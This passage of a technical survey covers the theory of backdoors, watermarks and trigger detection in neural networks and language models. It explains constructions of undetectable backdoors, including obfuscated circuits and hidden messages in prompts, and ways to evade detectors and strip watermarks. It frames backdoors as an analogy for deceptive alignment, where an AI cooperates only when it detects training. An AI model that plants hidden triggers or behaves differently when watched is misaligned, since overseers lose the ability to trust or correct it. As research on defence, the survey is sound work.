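The two schemes have a similar problem with secrecy. Once the owner reveals z, which doesn't contain the owner's name, anyone can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to keep z secret. This should take much less computation than in the 2018 scheme, because the statement to be proved covers two runs of the network instead of one run for each of about 200 secret triggers. The verifier would probably still need the suspect network's weights.

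The 2026 theorem gives no guarantee against removal, because it doesn't cover a thief who changes the network. Under the 2018 theorem, removal is hard if the backdoor is persistent. A simple calculation suggests that removal is easy here. Suppose n = 10,000 and a thief, without knowing z or doing any training, adds random noise to the first layer's weights, equal to 1% of their typical size. The layer's response to an ordinary input changes by about 1%. Its response to z, which was almost zero, becomes as large as its response to changing a single pixel by one, which anyone can do without a key.

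Distillation should also remove the mark, because the marked network's answers to ordinary inputs contain almost no information about z. The method can therefore identify an exact copy, but not one that a thief has altered with little effort.

### The lattice assumptions

Several of these results assume that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a short step between two grid points. For the CLWE construction, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems has no polynomial-time algorithm that works on every lattice, even on a quantum computer. Bogdanov and colleagues also rely on the hardest lattice problems being hard to solve. Neither result requires the lattices to have any special structure.

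In November 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that two of these problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Both involve structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that this structure makes cryptographic systems more efficient and that the new algorithm exploits it.

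The result doesn't appear to affect the white-box backdoors. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for these systems. An algorithm for one special family of lattices also doesn't contradict an assumption about the hardest lattices.

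The watermark of Ngo and colleagues is more exposed because it uses Dilithium2, an early version of ML-DSA, a US standard that uses structured lattices. But the new algorithm poses no practical threat to it at present. The algorithm has an advantage only when the algebraic structures are extremely large, and those in ML-DSA are small and fixed in size. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, though it expects the attack to improve. The 2022 theorem works with any secure signature scheme, so an owner could also switch to one that doesn't use lattices.

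## When a trigger can be caught at run time

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor still sees every input it receives, and may be able to recognise a trigger and ignore the model's answer. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu model this task as a game and prove when the defender can win. Their results also matter for watermarking, because a thief who can recognise the owner's triggers can refuse to answer them.

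### The game

The game is played with a class H of rules that label inputs 0 or 1. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution P of inputs and an original rule h in H.
2. A random draw from P determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored rule h* in H. It must give x* a different label from h, and the two rules may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from P.
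4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives h with a new random input, or h* with the trigger. The defender should accept in the former case and reject in the latter.

The defender has white-box access to the rule they receive and can draw more inputs from P labeled by that rule, but they never see the other rule. If no rule in H meets the conditions in step 3, the attacker can't win with a backdoor. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing already achieves a confidence of 1/2, so only higher values are useful.

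This attacker can replace the original rule with any other rule in the class that meets the conditions. It is therefore stronger than Manoj and Blum's attacker, which can only add examples to the training set.

### Why the trigger must be random

Suppose inputs are strings of 20 bits, all equally likely, and each rule in H gives the label 1 to a single input and 0 to the other million or so. The attacker commits to a rule h, which labels only some input a as 1. The trigger x* is almost certainly a different input, which h labels 0, so h* must be the rule that labels only x* as 1. The defender can therefore reject every input that the given rule labels 1. This fails only when a random draw hits a, which happens about once in a million games.

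If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original rule, they can let h be the rule that singles out x* and h* be the rule that singles out some other random input. The two rules disagree on only two inputs, about 0.000002 of all inputs. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a random rule from the class and an unrelated random input. Christiano and colleagues show that the attacker can make the two cases identical, so no strategy wins more than half the time.

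An attacker who could pick the trigger could use the same trick by choosing *a* at random and then naming it as the trigger. In both versions the attacker removes an existing exception instead of planting a new one, and nobody who sees a single rule can tell which happened. The class in this example has a VC dimension of only 1, so the defender's failure is not due to the richness of the class.

### The best possible confidence

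Write d for the VC dimension of H. With unlimited computing power, the best confidence a defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity within constant factors of dε. The proof supplies constants. Some defender always reaches max(1/2, 1 − 15dε), and none can exceed max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2). For a class with VC dimension 1,000, this gives:

| ε | Confidence a defender can guarantee | Confidence no defender can exceed |
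|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 0.985 | 0.9995 |
| 10^(−4) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10^(−2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Defence is impossible at ε = 0.01 because the attacker can choose 999 points that the class shatters, make them equally likely, and label each by a coin toss. Changing the trigger's label affects only 1/999 of the distribution, well below ε. The labels are still uniformly random after the change, so the defender cannot detect it.

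In the earlier example with 100 triggers among a billion equally likely inputs, ε is 10^(−7). The guarantee is then better than guessing only if the VC dimension is below about 333,000, and a network with millions of weights can easily exceed that. For modern networks, the theorem therefore mostly describes how defence scales and doesn't guarantee that it works.

### Predicting and voting

The defender predicts the label that the original rule h gives to the input, then compares it with the label from the rule they received. A correct prediction matches if they received h and differs if they received the backdoored rule h*, because h and h* disagree on the trigger.

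Christiano and colleagues use a prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that takes m − 1 labelled random examples and predicts the label of one more input, with an error probability of at most d/m. The example labels come from the rule under suspicion, so a sample can mislead the method if it contains an input on which h* and h disagree. A larger sample improves the prediction but is also more likely to contain such an input. Setting m just above 1/(5ε) keeps the probability of this to at most one in five. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples and rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from the rule's label.

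With d = 1,000 and ε = 10^(−6), each sample has 200,000 examples, and a prediction from a good sample is wrong with probability at most 0.5%. Bad samples occur independently, so in 2,000 votes the chance that a quarter or more of the samples are bad is below 0.00005. Voting is less effective against ordinary prediction errors, because an input that is hard to predict may be hard every time. Markov's inequality limits the chance that these errors make the vote give the wrong answer to 1% when the defender has h and 2% when the defender has h*. The average is 1.5%, which gives the 0.985 in the table.

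The trigger must be random here too. The prediction method's error rate is an average over random inputs, and it applies to x* only because x* is drawn at random after the attacker fixes h.

Instead of relearning the rule thousands of times, the defender can draw one random rule from the neighbourhood of the one they received, with closer rules more likely, and check whether the two agree on the input. This weakens the guarantee by a logarithmic factor. For a neural network, Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating the draw by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, much as Bansal and colleagues do to certify a watermark.

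This doesn't contradict the theorems on undetectable backdoors, which concern a tester who has the model but no triggered input. The defender here has a particular input to judge. In the signature construction, for example, anyone with white-box access can see the signature check succeed when a triggered input arrives. The voting guarantee doesn't extend to that construction, because a key holder makes triggers deliberately instead of drawing them from P.

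### Limited computing power

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ when ε is below some inverse polynomial in 1/δ and the input length n. Some limit on ε is unavoidable, because even a defender with unlimited computing time fails when dε is large.

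Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote but replaces the slow prediction method with the PAC learner. For a confidence of 0.99, 922 votes are enough if the learner's ε and δ are both set to about 0.0008.

A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least when programs can consult a random oracle, a truly random function available to everyone. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2^n rules that take their labels from this oracle. Learning such a rule is infeasible because its labels are effectively random. Defending the class is trivial because any two rules disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid h* to choose. In a less trivial version, each rule also has one input with a specially assigned label. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender only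 has to check whether the input is the special one. Both classes are artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any natural class has the same property.

Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to scramble circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that compute the same function.

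The attacker's original rule is a scrambled circuit for a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Once the attacker knows the trigger x*, they "puncture" the key at that input. The punctured key still computes the function everywhere else but gives no usable information about the function's value at x*. The attacker then builds a circuit from the punctured key, writes in the wrong label for x*, and scrambles the result.

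A circuit built the same way as the backdoored one, but with the correct label written in, computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes it indistinguishable from the original. Changing that label from correct to wrong is also undetectable, because the correct label looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key. The defender therefore can't tell the backdoored circuit with its trigger from the original circuit with a random input.

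In this attack, h* and h disagree on one input out of 2^n. The VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits grows only polynomially in n, so dε is tiny, and only limited computing power keeps a defender from winning almost every time.

### Catching a trigger in a decision tree

A decision tree labels a string of bits by checking one bit at a time and branching on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can protect trees of polynomial size in the time it takes to run the tree once. The defender counts how many different bits the tree checks before it reaches a leaf, and rejects the input if there are too many.

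This works because a leaf that the tree reaches after checking k bits receives 2^(−k) of all inputs. In a tree with at most s leaves, the leaves that each receive at most δ/s of the inputs together receive at most δ, so a random input rarely reaches one. A backdoored tree has to put the trigger in such a leaf. Otherwise, many other inputs would reach the same leaves as the trigger in both trees, and the trees would disagree on all of them, so the share of inputs on which they disagree would exceed ε. The argument requires ε to be below δ²/s². With 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender rejects any input for which the tree checks 17 or more bits, and ε must be below 10^(−10).

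Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reaches an answer, without relearning the rule. They also show that looking for unusual internal activity can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, although each of its gates receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. When the trigger arrives, a defender therefore sees no rare activity at any gate unless they first rewrite the formula in a simpler form.

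They are interested in such defences because of AI alignment. They treat a backdoor as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. Nobody draws the trigger at random in that case, so a defence that depends on random triggers may not work. They think a mechanistic defence is more likely to work, if it can identify the part of the model that recognises training.

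### Backdoors planted through labels

The attacker in the circuit theorem writes the backdoored circuit directly. Kaneko proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training labels can't use the same cryptographic barrier to hide a trigger.

The proof uses the fact that if training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, the training procedure is itself an algorithm for learning the trigger rule from that many examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run it too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a trigger rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

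Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models partly memorised their training examples but reached only 50% to 51% accuracy on new lists, and the defenders' models did no better.

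The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, and obtaining them may be the hardest part in practice. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. When a trigger consisted of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When a trigger required ten strings to appear together, most runs missed the target of 5% error.

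### Detection without knowing the attack

The defenders discussed so far know something about the attack, such as the class of rules or how the trigger arose. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors that must work against any attack. The attacker may replace a fixed share of the N training examples with examples from another distribution. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker replaced any training examples. Its error rate, averaged over clean and poisoned cases, must be at most α for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that barely overlap.

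They prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If an example can take infinitely many values, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 1/2. This remains true for a detector that has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. If an example can take only K values, a guarantee requires a training set of at least roughly

√(βK · ln(1/(2α))),

where β is the permitted overlap between the distributions. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the minimum for CIFAR-10 images is 10^3697 examples, and the actual training set has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only around ten.

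The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to take any of K values, and the attacker secretly picks βK of these values at random and draws all the poison from that list. A detector without the list can't distinguish the poison from fresh random values until some values repeat. With K = 10^12, the list has a billion entries, and the detector needs a training set of about 40,000 examples.

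This worst case differs greatly from an ordinary backdoor. If the clean data are uniform over every combination of image and label, the labels are noise and there is nothing to learn. Every poisoned example could also have been a clean one, so the attack need not make the model misbehave. A small simulation by Pichler and colleagues is closer to a real attack. For one family of statistical tests, they showed how an attacker who knows the test can shift the data and flip the labels without changing the test statistic's distribution. With half of 150 training points poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved, but the test did not detect the poisoning.

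The theorem extends to detectors that judge a single input. In this setting, half the cases are clean inputs given to clean models and half are triggers given to backdoored models. If there are infinitely many possible examples, a detector that must handle every attack can't guarantee better results than guessing. This is compatible with the voting defence because that defence works only for a class of limited VC dimension and a trigger drawn from the ordinary inputs.

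Detection becomes possible when the range of attacks or examples is small enough. In the easier setting, the detector has the training set and knows the clean distribution. With only ten possible values and a tenth of the data poisoned, about 26,500 training examples are then enough for an error rate of 10%. Pichler and colleagues also note that nearly all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

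### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender can also skip detection and treat every model as if it had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. This can work even if the backdoor is undetectable, because the defender never has to decide whether the model is clean.

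They require the cleaned model to be accurate and to have almost the same distribution no matter which accurate model the defender starts from, so an attacker's choice among accurate models makes almost no difference. For models that output numbers, a weaker version allows the cleaned model's answers to differ slightly.

One method applies when the true labels are close to a linear function of n input numbers and the inputs are uniform over a convex region. To get a clean answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. The model is accurate on most inputs, so it is probably right at both points, even if the attacker has corrupted its answer at x*. The defender fits a line to the two answers, computes its value at x*, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median of these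 values.

For example, if the model outputs 5.0 at distance 10 from x* and 5.2 at distance 11, the estimate at x* is 3.0. Extending the line magnifies small errors, so if each output may be off by 0.01, the estimate may be off by 0.21. In n dimensions the magnification is of order n, though a refined method reduces it if the noise in the true labels is harmless. The basic method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. A similar method works for polynomials, with larger magnification.

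Randomized smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, also combines a model's answers at several points, but all of them are close to x*. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing its accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this by spreading their queries over the entire region.

Another of their methods produces a complete clean model. Any function on strings of bits is a weighted sum of parities, functions that depend only on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Suppose every non-zero weight in the true function has size at least τ. A sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, then has large weights on the same parities, and an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin can find them by querying the model. The defender then estimates the weights from fresh labelled data. Only the list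 of parities comes from the suspect model, and that list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model.

The accuracy requirement is strict. For decision trees that check at most three bits, τ is 0.25, and the suspect model may be wrong on at most 0.043% of inputs. For trees that check up to log n bits, cleaning takes polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. A thief with only random examples could therefore use this method to strip a watermark from such a model with less computation than training a new one would take.

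These savings depend on the structure of the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that if the true labels follow no pattern, black-box access to the suspect model helps no more than a similar number of labelled examples. In their setting the attacker may choose the input x* but not the distribution, the reverse of Christiano and colleagues' game, where the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is chosen at random.

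### Classifiers that resist small changes

Backdoors with a secret key often work by changing an input very slightly, so they would have little effect on a classifier whose inputs mostly lie far from the boundary between labels. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) shows how to train such a classifier when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The benchmark is the most accurate classifier for which, at every distance r, an input lies within r of the boundary with probability at most Kr. The trained classifier has error at most ε higher than the benchmark, and at a chosen r it satisfies the same limit up to a constant factor.

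When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time for inputs with n coordinates is about n^(K²/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is n^100, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is impractical for training real networks.

Lange and colleagues also describe testable sanitization, a 2026 model from other researchers that starts from a finished classifier. Someone claims that few inputs lie near the classifier's boundary. The defender's algorithm either rejects the classifier or returns a similar one for which the claim is true, and it must not reject if the claim was true of the original. This works for any distribution of inputs, but the distance over which the returned classifier is robust shrinks by a factor of √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the factor is 28.

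## Watermark, defence or transferable attack

A thief can defeat an ownership test by answering the triggers correctly, or by recognising them and refusing to answer. Someone protecting a model against adversarial inputs wants the same two abilities. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) builds on this overlap to prove that every learning task its theorem covers has at least one of three things: a backdoor-based watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack produces ordinary-looking inputs that fool every model someone could train with comparable resources.

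### A watermark as an exchange

The theorem covers tasks with two labels. Each game starts by randomly drawing an input distribution P and a ground-truth function f. Both parties know the probability of each possible pair, but they learn about the drawn P and f only from random labelled examples.

Each party is a circuit whose computing budget is its number of logical gates. Reading an example also takes gates, so a small circuit can't use much data.

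For a watermark, the owner produces a model M and a list of trigger queries. The other party receives both and answers every query. If more than a fraction 2ε of the answers are wrong, the test treats that party's model as a copy. The scheme has to meet four conditions, each with a stated probability:

- Correctness: M has error at most ε.
- Uniqueness: some circuit of the owner's size gets at most a fraction 2ε of the queries wrong. It stands for a developer who trained a model independently.
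- Unremovability: no circuit of the thief's size does that well, even with M in hand.
- Undetectability: no circuit of the thief's size can reliably tell the trigger queries from ordinary inputs.

Uniqueness and unremovability conflict unless the thief's budget is smaller than the owner's, because a thief with the same budget could run the independent developer's circuit. The 2018 game allowed every efficient adversary, so the thief could retrain from scratch. The definition here includes the size limits.

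### What changed since 2018

Undetectability is a new requirement, and the abstract images of Adi and colleagues don't meet it, because anyone who expects photographs of animals and vehicles can see that they are different. Głuch and colleagues nevertheless list the 2018 scheme among those with empirical evidence of undetectability. Their ground-truth function also gives every input a real label, whereas *Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety* (Głuch, Nagarajan and Turan, 2024), an earlier poster on the same work, still allowed ⊥.

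In the 2018 test, the thief had to hand over an altered model without knowing the triggers. In the new exchange, the thief sees the queries before answering and can use the whole budget on them, but must answer nearly all of them correctly. With 1,000 triggers and ε = 0.01, a thief could make the 2018 test fail by changing the model's answers on 11 triggers. To pass as independent in the new exchange, the thief needs at least 980 correct answers.

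The new definition has no keys, commitments or dates, so it doesn't address false claims of ownership. Uniqueness doesn't protect every honest developer, because it requires only one circuit that passes. Unremovability guarantees that some honest developers will fail, since it applies to every circuit of the thief's size, including one that ignores M and trains honestly from scratch.

### Defences and attacks

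In the exchange that defines a defence, the defender trains a model M with error at most ε and sends it to an attacker, who returns a list of queries. The defender then either accepts the list or raises an alarm. The defender must accept ordinary inputs, and the attacker succeeds only if M gets more than a fraction 7ε of the queries wrong and the defender raises no alarm.

In a transferable attack, the attacker sends queries without seeing any model. The defender may train any model within its budget. The attack works if every such defender gets more than a fraction 2ε of the queries wrong and can't tell them from ordinary inputs.

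This is close to the definition of a watermark. If a small thief who has M can't answer or recognise the triggers, neither can a small party without M. A watermark's triggers are therefore already an attack on small models, and they count as a watermark because some larger circuit can answer them.

### The game between marker and remover

The proof sets up a game between two circuits of size s, a marker that tries to plant a watermark and a remover that tries to defeat it. The marker produces a model M and a list of queries. A coin toss determines whether the remover receives M with those queries or with ordinary inputs. The remover returns answers and may raise an alarm.

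If M is inaccurate, the remover wins. Otherwise, the remover wins on the marker's queries if its error rate is at most 2ε or it raises the alarm. On ordinary inputs, its error rate must be at most 2ε and it must not raise the alarm.

One side's gain is the other's loss, so von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games applies. If both sides may choose their circuits at random, the game has a value, which is a probability of winning that the remover can guarantee and the marker can keep the remover from exceeding. The proof treats values on either side of 19/24 as separate cases.

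Suppose first that the value is at least 19/24. A defender can then use the remover as a checker. The defender trains M honestly, runs the remover on the incoming queries, and raises an alarm if the remover does or if the remover and M disagree on more than a 3ε fraction of the answers. An attacker who makes M err on more than a 7ε fraction of the queries without causing that much disagreement must also make the remover err on more than a 4ε fraction. The remover then loses the game, which happens too rarely for such attacks to succeed more than 11/24 of the time.

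If the value is below 19/24, no remover of size s can answer the marker's queries or recognise them often enough, so the queries satisfy unremovability and undetectability. If some circuit of the owner's larger size, S, can answer them with probability at least 21/24, the marker's strategy is a watermark. Otherwise, it is a transferable attack.

The theorem states that even circuits of size S cannot detect this attack, but the proof shows this only for the smaller circuits used in the game.

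These are the probabilities in the formal theorem:

| Option | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The owner's model is accurate | at least 42% |
| Watermark | The independent developer's circuit passes | at least 87.5% |
| Watermark | A small thief passes | at most 79% |
| Defence | The defender accepts ordinary inputs | at least 54% |
| Defence | An attacker succeeds | at most 46% |
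| Transferable attack | A defender gets more than 2ε wrong | at least 12.5% |

This watermark is very weak by the standards of the 2018 theorem, which required a thief's chance of defeating the watermark to be negligible. Here a thief may succeed nearly four times out of five. The theorem still separates the cases, but an owner couldn't rely on such a watermark in court.

### The square-root gap

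The sizes S and s differ because good strategies in the game are random. The marker's best strategy may mix an enormous number of circuits, but Lipton and Young proved that a mixture of roughly s log s of them is nearly as good. A single circuit containing all of these has size about s², up to logarithmic factors, so s is about √S.

An owner with 10^18 gates would thus be protected against thieves with about 10^9, a billionth as many. Actual attacks have used a much larger share, such as the 23% of the training time that Lukas and colleagues used on ImageNet.

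The formal theorem also gives the owner a large compute budget, S. It assumes that a circuit of size about √S/log S can learn an accurate model, so S is at least roughly the square of what ordinary training needs. Making a watermark from this theorem could take that much compute.

Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that, against an attacker with budget T, a budget of about T² is enough to build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. The constants are large, though. For T = 10^6, T² is 10^12, but the bound in the proof requires a mixture of tens of billions of circuits with a million gates each, or more than 10^16 gates in total.

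They add that the failure of a procedure with budget T² is evidence of a transferable attack, which would rule out watermarks. This inference is weak because another procedure might have worked, and even if no defence exists, the theorem allows for either a watermark or a transferable attack.

The theorem also does not provide a way to find a watermark, defence or transferable attack. Solving the game exactly would require searching every circuit of size s. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and using iterative algorithms for large games, but they leave this to future work.

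### Only for some input sizes

The proof treats each input length n separately. At every n, one of the three options exists, but it may be a watermark at one length and a defence at the next. The theorem therefore shows only that one option exists "with frequency" one third. Formally, as n grows, the share of lengths up to n at which that option exists eventually stays above any given number below 1/3.

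Even this doesn't follow from the argument. Suppose the three options take turns, and each turn lasts 100 times as long as all earlier turns combined. At the end of a watermark turn, the other two options together account for less than 1% of the lengths so far. The same happens on the other options' turns, so each option's share repeatedly falls below 1%. It does follow that some option's share keeps returning to about a third or more. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) uses "frequency" in this weaker sense.

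### A defence against every attacker

Two further results, for classes with bounded VC dimension d, show that the outcome depends heavily on the budgets. In the first, the defender withstands attackers with unlimited computing power. The defender's budget need only be polynomial in d and 1/ε if a rule that fits the examples can be found efficiently.

The defender draws N = d·log²(d)/ε³ labelled examples and publishes a rule that fits them. After receiving N queries, the defender runs Rejectron, an algorithm from 2020 that compares the queries with the training examples and abstains on the suspicious ones. With high probability, it abstains on at most ε/2 of ordinary inputs. It mislabels at most ε/2 of any list of queries. The defender raises an alarm if Rejectron abstains on more than 2ε/3 of the list. Without an alarm, the published rule's error on the list is therefore at most 2ε/3 + ε/2,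 which is less than 2ε.

This rules out transferable attacks on defenders with that budget, but not the kind of test that Adi and colleagues proposed. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, N is about 48 billion. A judge could hide 100 triggers among that many ordinary queries. Even if the model got every trigger wrong, its error on the list would rise by about two in a billion, so the defence would still count as successful.

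Unlike in the run-time game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker here has no say over the distribution but may choose every query.

### A watermark against very small thieves

The second result is a watermark for a class that also has VC dimension d. The inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100d², all equally likely, and f gives the label 1 to exactly d of them. The owner samples on the order of d/ε examples, picks some of those labelled 1 as triggers, and trains M to label them 0. In the test, the owner sends the triggers half the time and ordinary inputs the other half.

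The proof covers thieves of size d/100. For d = 10^6, that is 10,000 gates, and each input takes 47 bits, so the thief can read only about 200 inputs. These almost certainly include no trigger, and the thief cannot detect that M is wrong on the queries. Even so, the limit on the thief's success is 56%, because repeating M's answers usually works when the owner sends ordinary inputs.

A defence and a watermark can coexist here because the defender in the first result has the resources to learn from a great many examples and this thief does not.

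However, the proof as written doesn't establish uniqueness, and without uniqueness the triggers are only an attack on small models. Every trigger has the true label 1, which only one input in 100d has. For d = 10^6, a model that always answers 0 is wrong on one input in 100 million, yet it gets every trigger wrong. An independently trained model would do much the same, because its training examples would include few or no triggers. The test would then identify an honest developer's model as a copy. Głuch and colleagues argue that the triggers are a random subset of all inputs, so an accurate model should do well on them. That is true of the triggers' positions before anyone knows f, but not of their labels.

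### An attack built from encryption

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues construct a task from points on a circle. A line through the centre at a random angle separates the two labels. Half of the examples are unencrypted. In the other half, the point and its label are both encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

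The attacker uses the plain examples to find roughly where the line is, then encrypts points close to it and mixes them with ordinary plain points. The defender can't tell an encrypted point near the line from any other encrypted point. To answer correctly on the points near the line, the defender would have to locate the line to within about ε², which takes more examples than it can read.

The attacker's budget is about 1,000/ε^1.3 and the defender's is 1/(100ε²), so the attacker has the smaller budget once ε is below about 7 × 10^(−8). The attack consists of 16/ε queries and succeeds if the defender gets more than 32 of them wrong, which is only about twice the 16 or so errors that a model with error ε would make on that many ordinary inputs.

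The main theorem is about classification and doesn't cover this example. The encryption is randomised, so the same label has many valid encryptions and an input can have many correct answers. The example therefore doesn't prove that the third option is needed for classification.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss use standard public-key encryption to give an example in which each input has a single correct label. An ordinary input contains a bit and an encryption of the same bit, and the label is that bit. A model can learn to output the unencrypted bit. The attacker sends an encrypted bit next to an unrelated random bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model that outputs the unencrypted bit is then wrong half the time, and no efficient defender can do noticeably better or detect the mismatch without breaking the encryption.

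Some computational hardness of this kind is unavoidable. Głuch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any task with a transferable attack yields two distributions that differ substantially but that no circuit of the defender's size can distinguish. Cryptographers can normally build pseudorandom generators from such a pair, but that construction doesn't automatically apply here, because sampling from these distributions requires access to examples of the task.

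Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also remove the watermark from the list of outcomes, proving that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence when one side's budget is roughly the square of the other's. Their definition of a defence is looser, requiring only that the alarm rates on attacks and on ordinary inputs differ. Watermarks in the earlier sense still exist, but at this budget gap they count as attacks on the party with the smaller budget.

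Their guarantees are stronger than those they derive from the earlier proof. For an attack that makes small models err at least 21% of the time, the permitted difference in alarm rates falls from 0.58 to 0.02. The matching defence limits an undetected attacker to an error rate of 54%, down from 92%, but 54% is still worse than guessing between two labels. If the attack only needs to cause errors 10% of the time, the limit for the defence falls to 25%.

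## Trigger-based marks in language and other generative models

Most of the definitions so far concern models that pick a label. A language model or image generator, however, could give many acceptable outputs for most requests. The 2018 definition depends on a ground-truth function f that gives each input a single correct label. Without such a function, it is unclear what counts as a wrong answer on a trigger, or what it means for a marked model to be accurate on other inputs.

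### The 2018 definition, term by term

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, define a backdoor by comparing three such models: the original model M, the backdoored model M̂, and a model M′ that the attacker wants to run in secret. A prompt t may contain a hidden message, which M̂ checks against a secret condition:

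- If the message fails the check, M̂(t) ≈ M(t).
- If it passes, M̂(t) ≈ M′(t).

The original model takes the place of f, and closeness to it replaces ε-accuracy. The symbol ≈ means that two probability distributions are close, but the definition doesn't specify how close. One natural measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ε for every next token, it is at most mε for a reply of m tokens. With ε = 0.001 and 500 tokens, the bound is 0.5, so small differences at each token may add up to noticeably different text.

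Nobody can compare two models on every prompt, so in practice researchers compare their scores on ordinary tasks. The other terms change too:

| 2018 definition | Counterpart for a generative model |
|---|---|
| Input x | A prompt, plus any instructions that the service adds |
| Label | A whole reply or image, usually drawn at random |
| Ground-truth function f | The unmarked model, or tasks with answers that someone can check |
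| Undefined label ⊥ | None, since even a nonsense prompt can have an acceptable reply |
| ε-accuracy | Closeness to the unmarked model, estimated from test scores |
| Trigger set T | A list of secret prompts, or all prompts that meet a secret condition |
| Wrong label T_L(x) | A reply that an unmarked model would rarely give |

The change from "wrong" to "rare" affects the judge most. The judge can see that "truck" is the wrong label for a photograph of a frog, but can't tell how rare a reply is just by reading it. To find out, the judge has to try the prompt on other models or know how the owner chose the reply.

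Randomness also complicates the test, because a chatbot, unlike Classify, may not always give the same answer to the same input. If a marked model gives the chosen reply 70% of the time, asking five times raises the chance of seeing it at least once to 99.8%, but also makes a false match up to five times as likely.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has the weights. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, that honest trainers obfuscate their models too, and that there is a way to hide messages in prompts. In their example, a typo encodes 1 and the normal spelling encodes 0.

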